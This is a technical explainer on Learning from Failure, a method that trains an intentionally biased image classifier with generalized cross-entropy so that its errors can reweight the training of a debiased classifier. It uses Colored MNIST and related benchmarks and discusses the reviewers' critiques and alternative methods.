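# Learning from failure: training a debiased classifier with an intentionally biased network

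## Shortcuts in training data and the two-network remedy

Learning from Failure (LfF) is a method for training a classifier on data in which an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanies the correct label. A neural network trained on such data in the ordinary way tends to rely on that feature and fail on the few cases where it points to the wrong answer. LfF trains two networks at once. The first is deliberately trained to rely on the irrelevant feature, and the samples it gets wrong receive extra weight in training the second, which is the network used in practice. The method doesn't require labels for the irrelevant feature. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and several later methods keep its two-network design but change other parts.

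Colored MNIST shows the problem in a simple form. MNIST is a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random, paired each digit from 0 to 9 with one of them, and coloured the images with slightly noisy versions of these colours. In the version where 99% of the training images have their digit's paired colour, the other 600 are spread across the 90 remaining pairs of digit and colour. Each digit therefore has about 5,940 images in its own colour, but only six or seven in each of the other nine.

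The task is to name the digit, so colour is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Many papers call it the bias attribute. Suppose most sevens are green. A green 7 is then a bias-aligned sample, because a rule based on colour alone would classify it correctly. A red 7 is a bias-conflicting sample, because the same rule would misclassify it even though its label is correct. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms slightly differently, counting a sample as conflicting whenever it lacks the feature typical of its class. On Colored MNIST, both definitions pick out the same 600 conflicting images.

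### Why colour is nearly enough

A classifier for ten digits produces ten scores for each image. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 6.9 when it is 0.001. Plain training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all training samples. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training.

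Now take a classifier that ignores shape altogether. For a green image it gives probability 0.99 to the digit 7 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine digits, and it treats the other colours in the same way. Its average loss on the training set is

0.99 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.01 × (−ln(0.01/9)) ≈ 0.010 + 0.068 = 0.078.

Guessing with probability 0.1 for every digit gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so colour alone removes about 97% of this loss. *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) uses this same share to measure how strongly a data set favours a given feature.

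Using shape could still remove the last 0.078, most of which comes from the 600 conflicting images. But a large network can also remove it by memorising those images one by one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed this on Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their network, trained in the standard way, classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 60.0%.

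A developer would normally see that average. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so any shortcut in the first is also in the second. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, since both give the right answers on it. They cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

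Li and Vasconcelos produced the same failure under controlled conditions. They trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits and tested it on the original grey ones. Where the link between colour and digit was strongest, accuracy on the grey digits fell close to 10%, the rate of random guessing, while accuracy on coloured test digits stayed high. Collecting more data in the same way would not have helped, because the new images would have been coloured the same way. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe validation and test splits that share the training set's correlations as a common reason why developers overestimate how well a model generalises.

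### Measuring accuracy when the shortcut fails

The shortcut shows up only if the test set has a different mix of samples or each kind of sample is scored separately. The table gives the colour-only classifier's results on four measures, assuming 10,000 test images in each of the first two rows.

| Measure | Test data | Score of the colour-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Same mix as in training: 9,900 aligned images, 100 conflicting | 99% |
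| Unbiased accuracy | Every digit equally often in every colour: 100 images for each of 100 pairs | 10% |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | The unbiased set without its aligned images: 9,000 images | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Each of the 100 pairs scored separately, and the lowest score taken | 0% |

The classifier scores 10% because it is right on the ten pairs in which digit and colour match and wrong on the other ninety. If a test set does not contain all pairs equally often, one can still compute unbiased accuracy by scoring each pair separately and averaging the scores, as Nam and colleagues did for photographs of faces. These figures depend on the number of classes. With two labels and two shortcut values, as in Waterbirds, half of the unbiased set is aligned, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

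Ordinary accuracy barely reflects how well a classifier handles images that conflict with the shortcut. If 100 of 10,000 images conflict, classifying all of them correctly rather than none raises total accuracy by only one percentage point.

In practice, networks usually rely on both colour and shape. In the 2020 experiments of Nam and colleagues, plain training on the 99% version gave an unbiased accuracy of 50.3% and a bias-conflicting accuracy of 44.8%. These figures imply near-perfect accuracy on the aligned images, so the same network would have scored over 99% on a test set with the same mix as the training set. With a stronger shortcut, a network can rely almost entirely on colour. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) coloured the backgrounds of the digits instead of the digits themselves. When 99.9% of the training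 images had the matching colour, a network with plain training scored 100% on similar test data and 10.4% on unbiased data.

Plain training still has this problem. On BiasedMNIST, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports an unbiased accuracy of 88.9% for plain training at 99% alignment and 66.1% at 99.7%. The difference between 88.9% and the 50.3% reported in 2020 does not show progress, because the papers use different versions of the data. Bahng and colleagues had already reported 89.1% at 99% alignment in 2019.

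### What a remedy may know about the shortcut

One obvious repair is to change how much each sample counts by multiplying its loss by a number, called a sample weight, before the losses are added up. On Colored MNIST, a weight of 891 on each of the 600 conflicting images and 1 on all the others would make every pair of digit and colour count equally, so colour would carry no information about the digit. This is risky because each conflicting pair has only six or seven images, which would count as much as several thousand. Seo and colleagues name overfitting to the few conflicting samples as the main limitation of weighting methods.

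The larger difficulty is knowing which 600 images to pick. Remedies differ in what they ask a human to supply for this purpose.

Some debiasing methods need the value of the shortcut for every training sample. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), by Sagawa and colleagues, groups the samples by label and shortcut value and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. REPAIR, by Li and Vasconcelos, learns to give low weight to samples whose label a simple classifier can predict from the shortcut alone. Annotators can label a shortcut only if someone has noticed it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes methods that use group labels as remarkably successful but notes that the labels often require domain knowledge and laborious annotation, and Delzer and Bender write that they are rarely available in practice.

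Other methods require knowing only the type of shortcut. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) introduces HEX, which is designed to reduce reliance on texture. HEX computes a description of each image's texture and removes from the network's output whatever can be predicted from that description. ReBias, by Bahng and colleagues, trains a network to be statistically independent of other networks whose design restricts them to the suspected shortcut, for example by limiting them to small patches of the image.

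Knowledge of this kind helps only if it fits the data. HEX targets texture, and Nam and colleagues measured its unbiased accuracy at 52.0% on Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, hardly more than plain training. On the digits with coloured backgrounds, Bahng and colleagues found that HEX averaged 18.0% over four strengths of the shortcut, far below the 51.2% for plain training.

LfF assumes only that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, so that a network learns it first. In their tables, Nam and colleagues mark the method as using no supervision, though they acknowledge that this assumption is a form of human knowledge, a yes-or-no judgement about the data. The method depends on that judgement, which can be wrong.

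The method also needs some conflicting samples. If every 7 in the training set were green and no other digit were, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the task was to name the digit or the colour. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this case impossible to solve without further information, and add that papers claiming to solve it usually rest on a hidden assumption. Seo and colleagues do report good results on training sets that are 100% aligned, but they use outside information. They use a pretrained vision-language model to list what is in each image, a statistical test to pick out suspicious features, and an image editor to create the missing conflicting samples.

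### The two networks in outline

LfF doesn't test whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, so the practitioner has to judge this beforehand. Training then updates both networks on each small batch of data. The biased network, f_B, uses a loss called generalized cross-entropy, which reduces the influence of samples it currently gets wrong. Early in training those are mostly the conflicting samples, so f_B learns to rely on colour. The debiased network, f_D, uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each sample weighted by comparing the two networks' losses on it. A green 7, which f_B classifies easily, soon gets a small weight, while a red 7, which f_B misclassifies, gets a weight close to one. When training ends, the practitioner discards f_B and keeps f_D. Later methods change different parts of this procedure. Some train several biased networks so that the weights or the choice of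 training samples no longer depend on the errors of a single one. Others swap features between images to give f_D more varied combinations of digit and colour than the 600 conflicting images contain. With any version, the practitioner still has to choose the settings, often without any labels for the shortcut, and then judge f_D on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. On such data for the 99% version of Colored MNIST, the original 2020 method reached 74.0%, compared with 50.3% for plain training.

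## Checking that the shortcut is learned before the task

LfF takes its sample weights from the biased network's errors, so it works only if that network learns the shortcut before the task. A network that learned shape first would classify a red 7 as easily as a green one, and its losses would not show which images break the link between color and digit. One short training run is enough to test this before training two networks and searching over settings.

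### Swapping the target and the shortcut

Nam and colleagues tested the idea by reversing the roles of the two features. On Colored MNIST, one network learned to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so any difference in how much the shortcut harms accuracy must come from the features themselves. They repeated the experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind usually shown with its own type of corruption, such as fog, snow or JPEG compression. In both data sets, 99% of the training images were aligned. For comparison, they trained networks on data without the correlation. All the accuracies below are on unbiased test data.

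| Data set | Target | Shortcut | After biased training data | After unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

A second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with mostly noise and blur as the corruptions, gave nearly the same results.

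Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on unbiased test data than training on data without the bias, and benign if it doesn't. Colour is therefore malignant for a network that names digits, while the digit is benign for a network that names colours. They explain the difference by saying that colour is easier to learn. But the swap experiment doesn't separately measure how easy each is to learn, and if the lower accuracy were the only evidence that colour is easier, the explanation would be circular.

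Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) supplied such a measure, called prediction depth, in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. After each layer of a network, a simple classifier predicts an image's class by comparing the layer's output for that image with its outputs for training images. The image's prediction depth is the first layer after which these predictions stop changing, and a low average depth means an easy data set. The researchers then stacked pairs of images from different data sets, so that either half alone determined the label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the stacked images. The top half served as the shortcut, and they blanked it out for the test.

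With clothing in the bottom half (average depth 3.9) and an aeroplane or car in the top half (6.8), the network scored 98.95% on the clothing alone. When a handwritten digit (2.2) replaced the vehicle, accuracy on the clothing fell to 50.75%, about chance for two classes. Both networks had scored over 99% with both halves visible. Replacing the clothing with Japanese characters gave the same contrast. The measure worked less well when the shortcut was a small white patch (1.1) and the task was to recognise digits (2.2). Accuracy then averaged 68.78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

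### How the losses move during training

The order of learning also shows in the training losses. Nam and colleagues found that when the bias is malignant, the loss on aligned samples quickly drops to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting samples first rises and starts to fall only once the aligned loss is close to zero. When the bias is benign, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable.

Every image starts with a loss of about 2.3, the loss of random guessing. The loss on a red 7 then rises because, as the network comes to rely on colour, it gives the image a higher probability of being whichever digit is usually red and a lower probability of being a 7. For the colour-only classifier described earlier, the loss on that image would be about 6.8.

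Nam and colleagues relate the curves to an earlier result by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017). *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* compared how networks fit real images and noise, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. For a network that has learned colour and has mostly seen green 7s, a red 7 is like a mislabelled image. Samples that really are mislabelled will also keep a high loss, so high loss alone can't distinguish them from samples like the red 7.

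*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) later examined theoretically how a shortcut delays learning of the task. It considered a shortcut with two values that agrees with the label in a share λ of the samples. Once part of the network predicts the label from the shortcut with the appropriate confidence, the gradient that drives learning of the task feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size, or about 0.04 times for λ = 0.99.

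*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, in one simple case, a two-layer network with ordinary training learns the shortcut first. The correct label depends on whether two input bits are equal, so neither bit is useful alone. A third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in most samples. The network's reliance on the third bit grows exponentially fast, and its confidence on the aligned samples then suppresses learning of the other two bits. If the share of conflicting samples shrinks towards zero as the number of input bits grows, accuracy on them also tends to zero, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the task without the shortcut. For a fixed share, there is only preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the task. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the assumptions behind many debiasing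 methods "tenuous", including the assumption that shortcuts are learned faster, which their proof supports only in their setting.

However, an easier shortcut is not always learned first. Qiu and colleagues also built data in which the shortcut and the task each consist of a series of steps, so that a network learns the simple steps first and builds on them. The shortcut had fewer steps, but the network learned both features at the same time. They then tried two methods that, like LfF, use a network at an early stage of training to find conflicting samples. The samples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the true conflicting ones (of all the samples in one set or the other, fewer than half were ever in both), and giving them more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues did not test LfF here, but they list it among the methods that depend on the shortcut being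 learned before the task. They add that the usual benchmarks have shortcuts much simpler than their tasks. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data where the two are closer in difficulty.

### Making the shortcut more or less obvious

If shortcuts do more harm when they are easier to learn, a more obvious shortcut should lower accuracy more. Nam and colleagues varied the severity of the corruption in Corrupted CIFAR-10 over four levels. As the corruption became more severe, unbiased accuracy with plain training fell from 35.37% to 29.30%, 26.44% and then 22.72%, which they take as support for their account.

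The series is weaker evidence than it looks, because severe corruption also hides the object, which makes the task harder. To separate the two effects, the paper would need a network trained on unbiased data at every level, but it has that comparison only for the last. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. At the mildest level, the paper reports 44.23% accuracy on conflicting images, which make up nine tenths of the unbiased test set. Accuracy on the whole set should therefore be at least 39.8%, but the paper reports 35.37%.

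"Learning from failure" varied the random noise in the colours of Colored MNIST, and accuracy stayed between 49.66% and 50.97%. This is probably because the ten colours remained easy to tell apart at every noise level. If so, the results don't show what would happen if colour became hard to recognise.

### What the reviewers objected to

In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Reviewer 2 of the paper by Nam and colleagues objected to the claim that LfF works without knowledge of the bias, because a quickly learned cue can be the one the user wants. Someone building a colour classifier, for example, would want the network to use colour and ignore the digit. To use LfF for classifying digits, the user therefore has to know both that colour is unwanted and that the network learns it faster than the digit.

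In their published reply, Nam and colleagues agreed to state more clearly that LfF relies on a yes-or-no judgement about the bias. The reviewer was satisfied, provided the final paper explained this fairly. The objection still matters to users because loss curves can show that a network learns colour first, but not whether colour is unwanted, which depends on what the classifier is for. The reviewer also pointed out that known shortcuts can influence the choice of settings through the validation data.

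Reviewer 4 doubted the division of biases into malignant and benign, since the same bias might change category with the architecture, the amount of data, the learning rate or the length of training. Nam and colleagues replied that they meant their definition to apply to a given setup, not as a global property of the bias. This answers the logical objection, but it also means a result for one network may not hold for another.

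Later experiments confirm the reviewer's suspicion. Murali and colleagues describe images of even and odd digits with a white patch in the left or right corner, depending on the class. A fully connected network learned to use the patch's position, while a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to their location did not. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that greater depth made networks more prone to shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned colour before shape, and that smaller batches reduced their reliance on the shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features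 as the training set grew. In some cases the complex feature was itself unreliable, and training on less data kept networks from relying on it.

Both reviewers also wanted a clearer account of what makes a cue quick to learn. Reviewer 4 suggested that texture-like cues such as colour tend to be malignant and shapes benign. *Position* (2026) summarises research that gives a more general answer, in which networks learn differences between class averages first, then how features vary together, and later more complex statistics. Colour on Colored MNIST fits this order, since the average image of each digit has its own colour. But *Position* also raises the possibility that networks simply prefer patterns that occur very often in the data.

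### Pretrained networks

Most image classifiers now start from pretrained weights, which can change which feature a network learns first. In experiments in *Representation biases* (2025), pretraining on the harder feature reversed the usual order. Ordinary pretraining has less consistent effects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs relied more on colour and texture than networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On medical images, pretraining increased reliance on shape in one data set and on texture in another. Reviewer 4's rule of thumb is therefore less reliable than testing which feature the network learns first.

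A pretrained network can still learn the shortcut before the task. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the swap experiment on chest X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. They kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only new layers on top. The model quickly learned the source of the image when trained to detect pneumonia, but showed almost no sign of learning the disease when trained to identify the source.

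Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured ease directly. For every pair of samples, they calculated how strongly a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other, and collected the results in a matrix K. If g is the list of labels, written as +1 or −1, the availability of that labelling is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

A labelling has high availability when training on one sample mostly helps the network with other samples that share its label, so the network learns the labelling quickly. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labelling on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. But these shortcut labellings came from the network's own predictions and mixed the shortcut feature with the true one. On Waterbirds, for example, the labelling separated waterbirds on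 water from everything else.

Their experiment with dogs and cats is more informative. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels and the network's predictions depended on it, so the shortcut was malignant. After pretraining on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability and the predictions followed them, so the same shortcut was benign.

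Availability can also be misleading. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network without pretraining first learned to call every image a landbird, because most of them were. At that stage, the background labelling scored lower than the true labels, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background labels than to the true ones.

### A check on a small labelled sample

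The check needs a few dozen aligned and a few dozen conflicting samples, with the suspected shortcut labelled by hand. If 1% of the data conflict, a random sample of 2,000 images will contain only about 20 of them. It is often quicker to find conflicting samples through file information, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, or to make them by editing images. Choosing the images with the highest loss would make the check circular.

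The practitioner keeps half of each kind out of training and trains one network with ordinary cross-entropy, using the architecture, starting weights, batch size and learning rate planned for f_B. During the first few passes through the data, they record the average loss on the aligned and the conflicting training samples separately for each class, because a rare class could otherwise produce a gap unrelated to the shortcut, as the landbirds did. Murali and colleagues found signs of the shortcut within two passes, though in prediction depth rather than loss. The practitioner then continues training until accuracy levels off and compares accuracy on the held-out aligned and conflicting samples.

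| Early training losses | Held-out accuracy at the end | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned loss falls fast, conflicting loss rises first | Much lower on conflicting samples | The bias is malignant in this setup and the network learns it first. LfF is worth trying. |
| Aligned loss falls fast, conflicting loss rises first | Similar on both | The network learns the shortcut first but recovers. LfF may add little. |
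| Both fall together | Similar on both | The bias appears benign, and plain training is probably enough. |
| Both fall together | Much lower on conflicting samples | The network probably learns both features at once. Its errors will be a poor guide to the conflicting samples, so a method that uses shortcut labels is safer. |

The result applies only to the shortcut that the practitioner labelled, and a data set may contain others. A benign result can also change with further training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks first trained on images where texture was a poor guide to the label relied less on texture, but fine-tuning on data with a strong texture shortcut quickly removed this benefit. The check is therefore worth repeating after any further fine-tuning on biased data.

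## Training the biased network

In standard training, a network that has learned colour eventually also uses shape or memorises individual images, so its loss on the conflicting images falls. LfF needs a biased network, f_B, whose loss on a conflicting image such as a red 7 stays high, so Nam and colleagues change the loss function.

### The loss and its origin

They train f_B with generalized cross-entropy (GCE). If the network gives probability p to the correct class, the loss is

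GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is a setting above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy. The numerator and the denominator both approach 0, so the limit is the ratio of their derivatives with respect to q. These are −p^q ln p and 1, which leaves −ln p. At q = 1 the loss is simply 1 − p, a straight line. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) has the two ends the wrong way round and states that q = 1 gives cross-entropy. A programmer who followed it and set q to 1 to switch GCE off would get its strongest form instead.

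Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed GCE for data in which some labels are wrong. They started from the known fact that, for any image, the linear loss 1 − p adds up to c − 1 over all c classes, whatever the network predicts. Random label errors therefore rescale and shift every classifier's average loss in the same way, so the classifier that is best on clean labels is also best on the faulty ones. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

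But the linear loss is hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu used it to train a network for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the network's best accuracy was 38.29%. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs. They proposed GCE with q between 0 and 1 as a compromise between resistance to wrong labels and ease of training.

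### Why conflicting samples are treated like label errors

Once the network relies on colour, it assigns as low a probability p to the label of a conflicting image, such as a red 7, as to the label of a mislabelled one. GCE depends only on p, so it keeps the network from fitting conflicting images just as it does mislabelled ones.

Zhang and Sabuncu tracked the average probability that a network gave to the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. Under cross-entropy, it stayed low at first and then rose quickly as the network memorised those labels. With GCE at q = 0.7, it stayed much lower. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern with a shortcut in place of label errors. On their chest X-rays, a network trained with GCE quickly fitted the images whose diagnosis was the usual one for their source and kept a much higher loss on the others.

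Reviewer 4 of the paper by Nam and colleagues found the choice of loss poorly motivated, writing that GCE was meant to reduce overfitting, whereas a biased network seems to need more of it. But the biased network should fit colour, a pattern shared by 59,400 images, as closely as possible without fitting the 600 exceptions, and GCE reduces how much it fits those exceptions.

### The gradient

Training changes the network in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows how much each sample counts. The derivative of GCE with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and that of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives p^q. By the chain rule, the same factor applies to every parameter θ of the network:

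∂GCE/∂θ = p^q × ∂CE/∂θ.

GCE amounts to cross-entropy with each sample weighted by p^q, recalculated at every step. With q = 0.7, the weight is about 0.93 for a sample with p = 0.9, but 0.20 for p = 0.1 and 0.04 for p = 0.01.

These weights don't fully determine how strongly a sample affects the network, because the cross-entropy gradient also depends on p. Under cross-entropy, a sample pushes up the logit of the correct class (its score before the softmax) with strength 1 − p, which grows as p falls. Under GCE, the strength is p^q(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives q(1 − p) = p, so the strength is greatest at p = q/(1 + q), or about 0.41 for q = 0.7.

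| Probability of correct class, p | Weight p^0.7 | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

### How a small lead grows

With ten classes, every image starts near p = 0.1 and has the same pull. As the network begins to learn colour, p for a green 7 rises from 0.1 towards 0.41, and its pull under GCE rises from 0.18 to 0.32, which speeds up the learning of colour. Meanwhile, p for a red 7 drops towards 0.01, and its pull falls from 0.18 to 0.04. Under cross-entropy, the green 7's pull would fall as the network learns it, while the red 7's would rise.

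The difference between cross-entropy and GCE is largest once the network has learned colour. The colour-only classifier described earlier gives p = 0.99 to aligned images and about 0.001 to conflicting ones. Under cross-entropy, the combined pull is then about 594 from the 59,400 aligned images and about 599 from the 600 conflicting images. Under GCE, the totals are about 590 and 5, so the conflicting images have almost no effect on training and the network becomes even more confident in its colour-based predictions.

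GCE strengthens whatever the network learns first, whether or not that is a shortcut such as colour, so the check in the previous section has to come before this training.

GCE also slows memorisation but doesn't prevent it, since p^q is small for a conflicting sample but never zero. In one of their tests, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and no data augmentation. GCE reached a final accuracy of 64.79%, hardly above the 62.38% for cross-entropy and well below the 74.31% for the linear loss. They attribute this to overfitting late in training. A truncated version of GCE did better, at 79.12%. It makes the loss constant for samples with p below 0.5, so they contribute no gradient. It can't be used from the first step because nearly every sample is below that threshold then.

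Luo and colleagues also warn that the biased network can memorise cases that conflict with the shortcut. They therefore train it repeatedly, starting from scratch each time and using labels derived from the previous network's predictions, so that the labels move closer to the shortcut. They used one round for the pneumonia images and two for a dataset in which the patient's gender was the shortcut for predicting a collapsed lung.

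### The choice of q

Nearly everyone sets q to 0.7, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Zhang and Sabuncu found that a higher q delayed overfitting to wrong labels but slowed training and, on clean data, lowered accuracy, so they chose 0.7 as a compromise. Reviewer 2 asked Nam and colleagues which value they had used and how they had chosen it. In the published paper, they explain that they took 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu's 2018 work, and Luo and colleagues did the same.

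The number of classes is some reason to choose a value of q other than 0.7. At the start of training, p is about one divided by the number of classes, so at q = 0.7 the weight is 0.62 with two classes, 0.20 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. With many classes, the biased network may therefore learn very slowly at first. Adam, the optimiser Nam and colleagues used, partly offsets this because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

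A practitioner can start with q = 0.7 and evaluate f_B on the aligned and conflicting samples labelled for the earlier check. If f_B's accuracy on the aligned samples isn't close to 100%, q is probably too high or training too short. If its loss on the conflicting training samples falls steadily, a higher q or a shorter run may help.

### What happens without GCE

To test GCE's contribution, Nam and colleagues trained f_B with ordinary cross-entropy and left the rest of LfF unchanged. In all three data sets, 99% of the training images were aligned. Each cell gives unbiased accuracy, then bias-conflicting accuracy.

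| Data set | Plain training | LfF, f_B with cross-entropy | LfF, f_B with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% / 44.83% | 49.90% / 44.44% | 74.01% / 74.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 22.72% / 14.24% | 25.15% / 17.21% | 41.37% / 39.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | 20.71% / 12.11% | 22.90% / 14.89% | 41.29% / 40.84% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF did no better than plain training when f_B was trained with cross-entropy. On the photographs, it gained about two points with cross-entropy and about 20 with GCE. The learning curves help explain the difference. Both versions of f_B reached 100% on aligned digits, but the cross-entropy version also classified about half of the conflicting digits correctly, while the GCE version stayed close to random guessing on them.

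If LfF's two networks learn in the same way, their losses are similar on every sample, so the weights are nearly equal and f_D trains almost as it would without reweighting, which is consistent with the 49.90% result.

The ablation is convincing evidence that f_B needs to be more biased than an ordinary network. It is weaker evidence for GCE in particular, because it compares GCE only with full training on cross-entropy and tries only one value of q. Reviewer 4 suggested two alternatives, focal loss and early stopping.

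Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^q, which emphasises the samples the network gets wrong, the opposite of what f_B needs. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCE for the biased network and bases the sample weights for the debiased network on focal loss.

### Stopping early

The reviewer also suggested stopping f_B's training before it learns the harder samples, which needs no special loss and takes less compute time. Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method, does this by training an ordinary network for a few epochs. It then marks as conflicting the training samples that the network misclassifies, and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

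It is hard to know when to stop training the biased network. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, point out that JTT relies on a validation set with shortcut labels to decide this, and that biased networks can memorise conflicting samples within very few epochs. GCE is still useful when training stops early. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), which introduced BiasEnsemble, trained several biased networks for only a small number of steps and still found GCE better than cross-entropy.

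LfF outperformed JTT on Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, reaching 74.01% against 61.68%. JTT did better on Waterbirds, where Ciranni and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% for JTT and 78.0% for LfF. The two methods also differ in how they train the final network, so these figures don't isolate the effect of early stopping.

### Limiting what the network can see

ReBias, by Bahng and colleagues, builds the bias into the architecture. For digits on coloured backgrounds, its biased network has the same layers as the main one, but each filter covers a single pixel instead of a 7 × 7 patch. The network averages the filters' outputs over the whole image, so it can detect which colours are present but not how they are arranged. It scored 100% on test data with the usual colours and exactly 10% on unbiased data, at all four strengths of the shortcut. Because longer training can't make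 it recognise shapes, there is no need to choose a stopping point or a value of q.

ReBias uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly the outputs of two networks depend on each other, instead of turning the restricted network's errors into sample weights. The main network learns to classify while keeping this dependence low, and the restricted network learns to classify while keeping it high. The main network therefore has to move away from the most similar shortcut-based classifier available. When 99.7% of the training images had the matching colour, this raised unbiased accuracy from 33.4% to 64.2%. At 99%, it reached 88.1%, compared with 89.1% for plain training.

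The developer has to build a network that can use the expected shortcut and little else. Bahng and colleagues suggest using small patches for texture, single frames for videos in which the scene reveals the action, and word lists for language tasks. This restriction worked less well on real photographs. Their patch-based network for nine classes of ImageNet photographs still scored 65.9% on a test adjusted for texture, far above the 11% expected from guessing, so it got many images right for reasons other than the suspected shortcut.

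### Making the biased network deeper

ReBias biases a network by restricting it. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) do nearly the opposite by letting the deeper of two networks become the biased one. They argue that each layer tends to lose some information about the image, and that features needing many dimensions to represent, such as a digit's shape, disappear sooner than simple ones such as colour. As described earlier, Hermann and colleagues also found that greater depth makes networks more prone to shortcuts.

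DeNetDM trains a deep and a shallow branch together. It adds their features, passes the sum to a shared classifier and applies ordinary cross-entropy. The deep branch soon classifies the aligned images by colour, so the shallow branch reduces the remaining loss by using shape. A second stage trains the final network, using the shallow branch as a teacher and the frozen deep branch to discourage that network from learning colour.

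The table gives the accuracy of each branch after the first stage, again with 99% alignment. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

| Colored MNIST, depth of branches | Branch | Conflicting images | Aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | Deep | 1.9% (0.3) | 99.9% (0.3) |
| 5 and 3 | Shallow | 83.2% (1.0) | 88.3% (2.3) |
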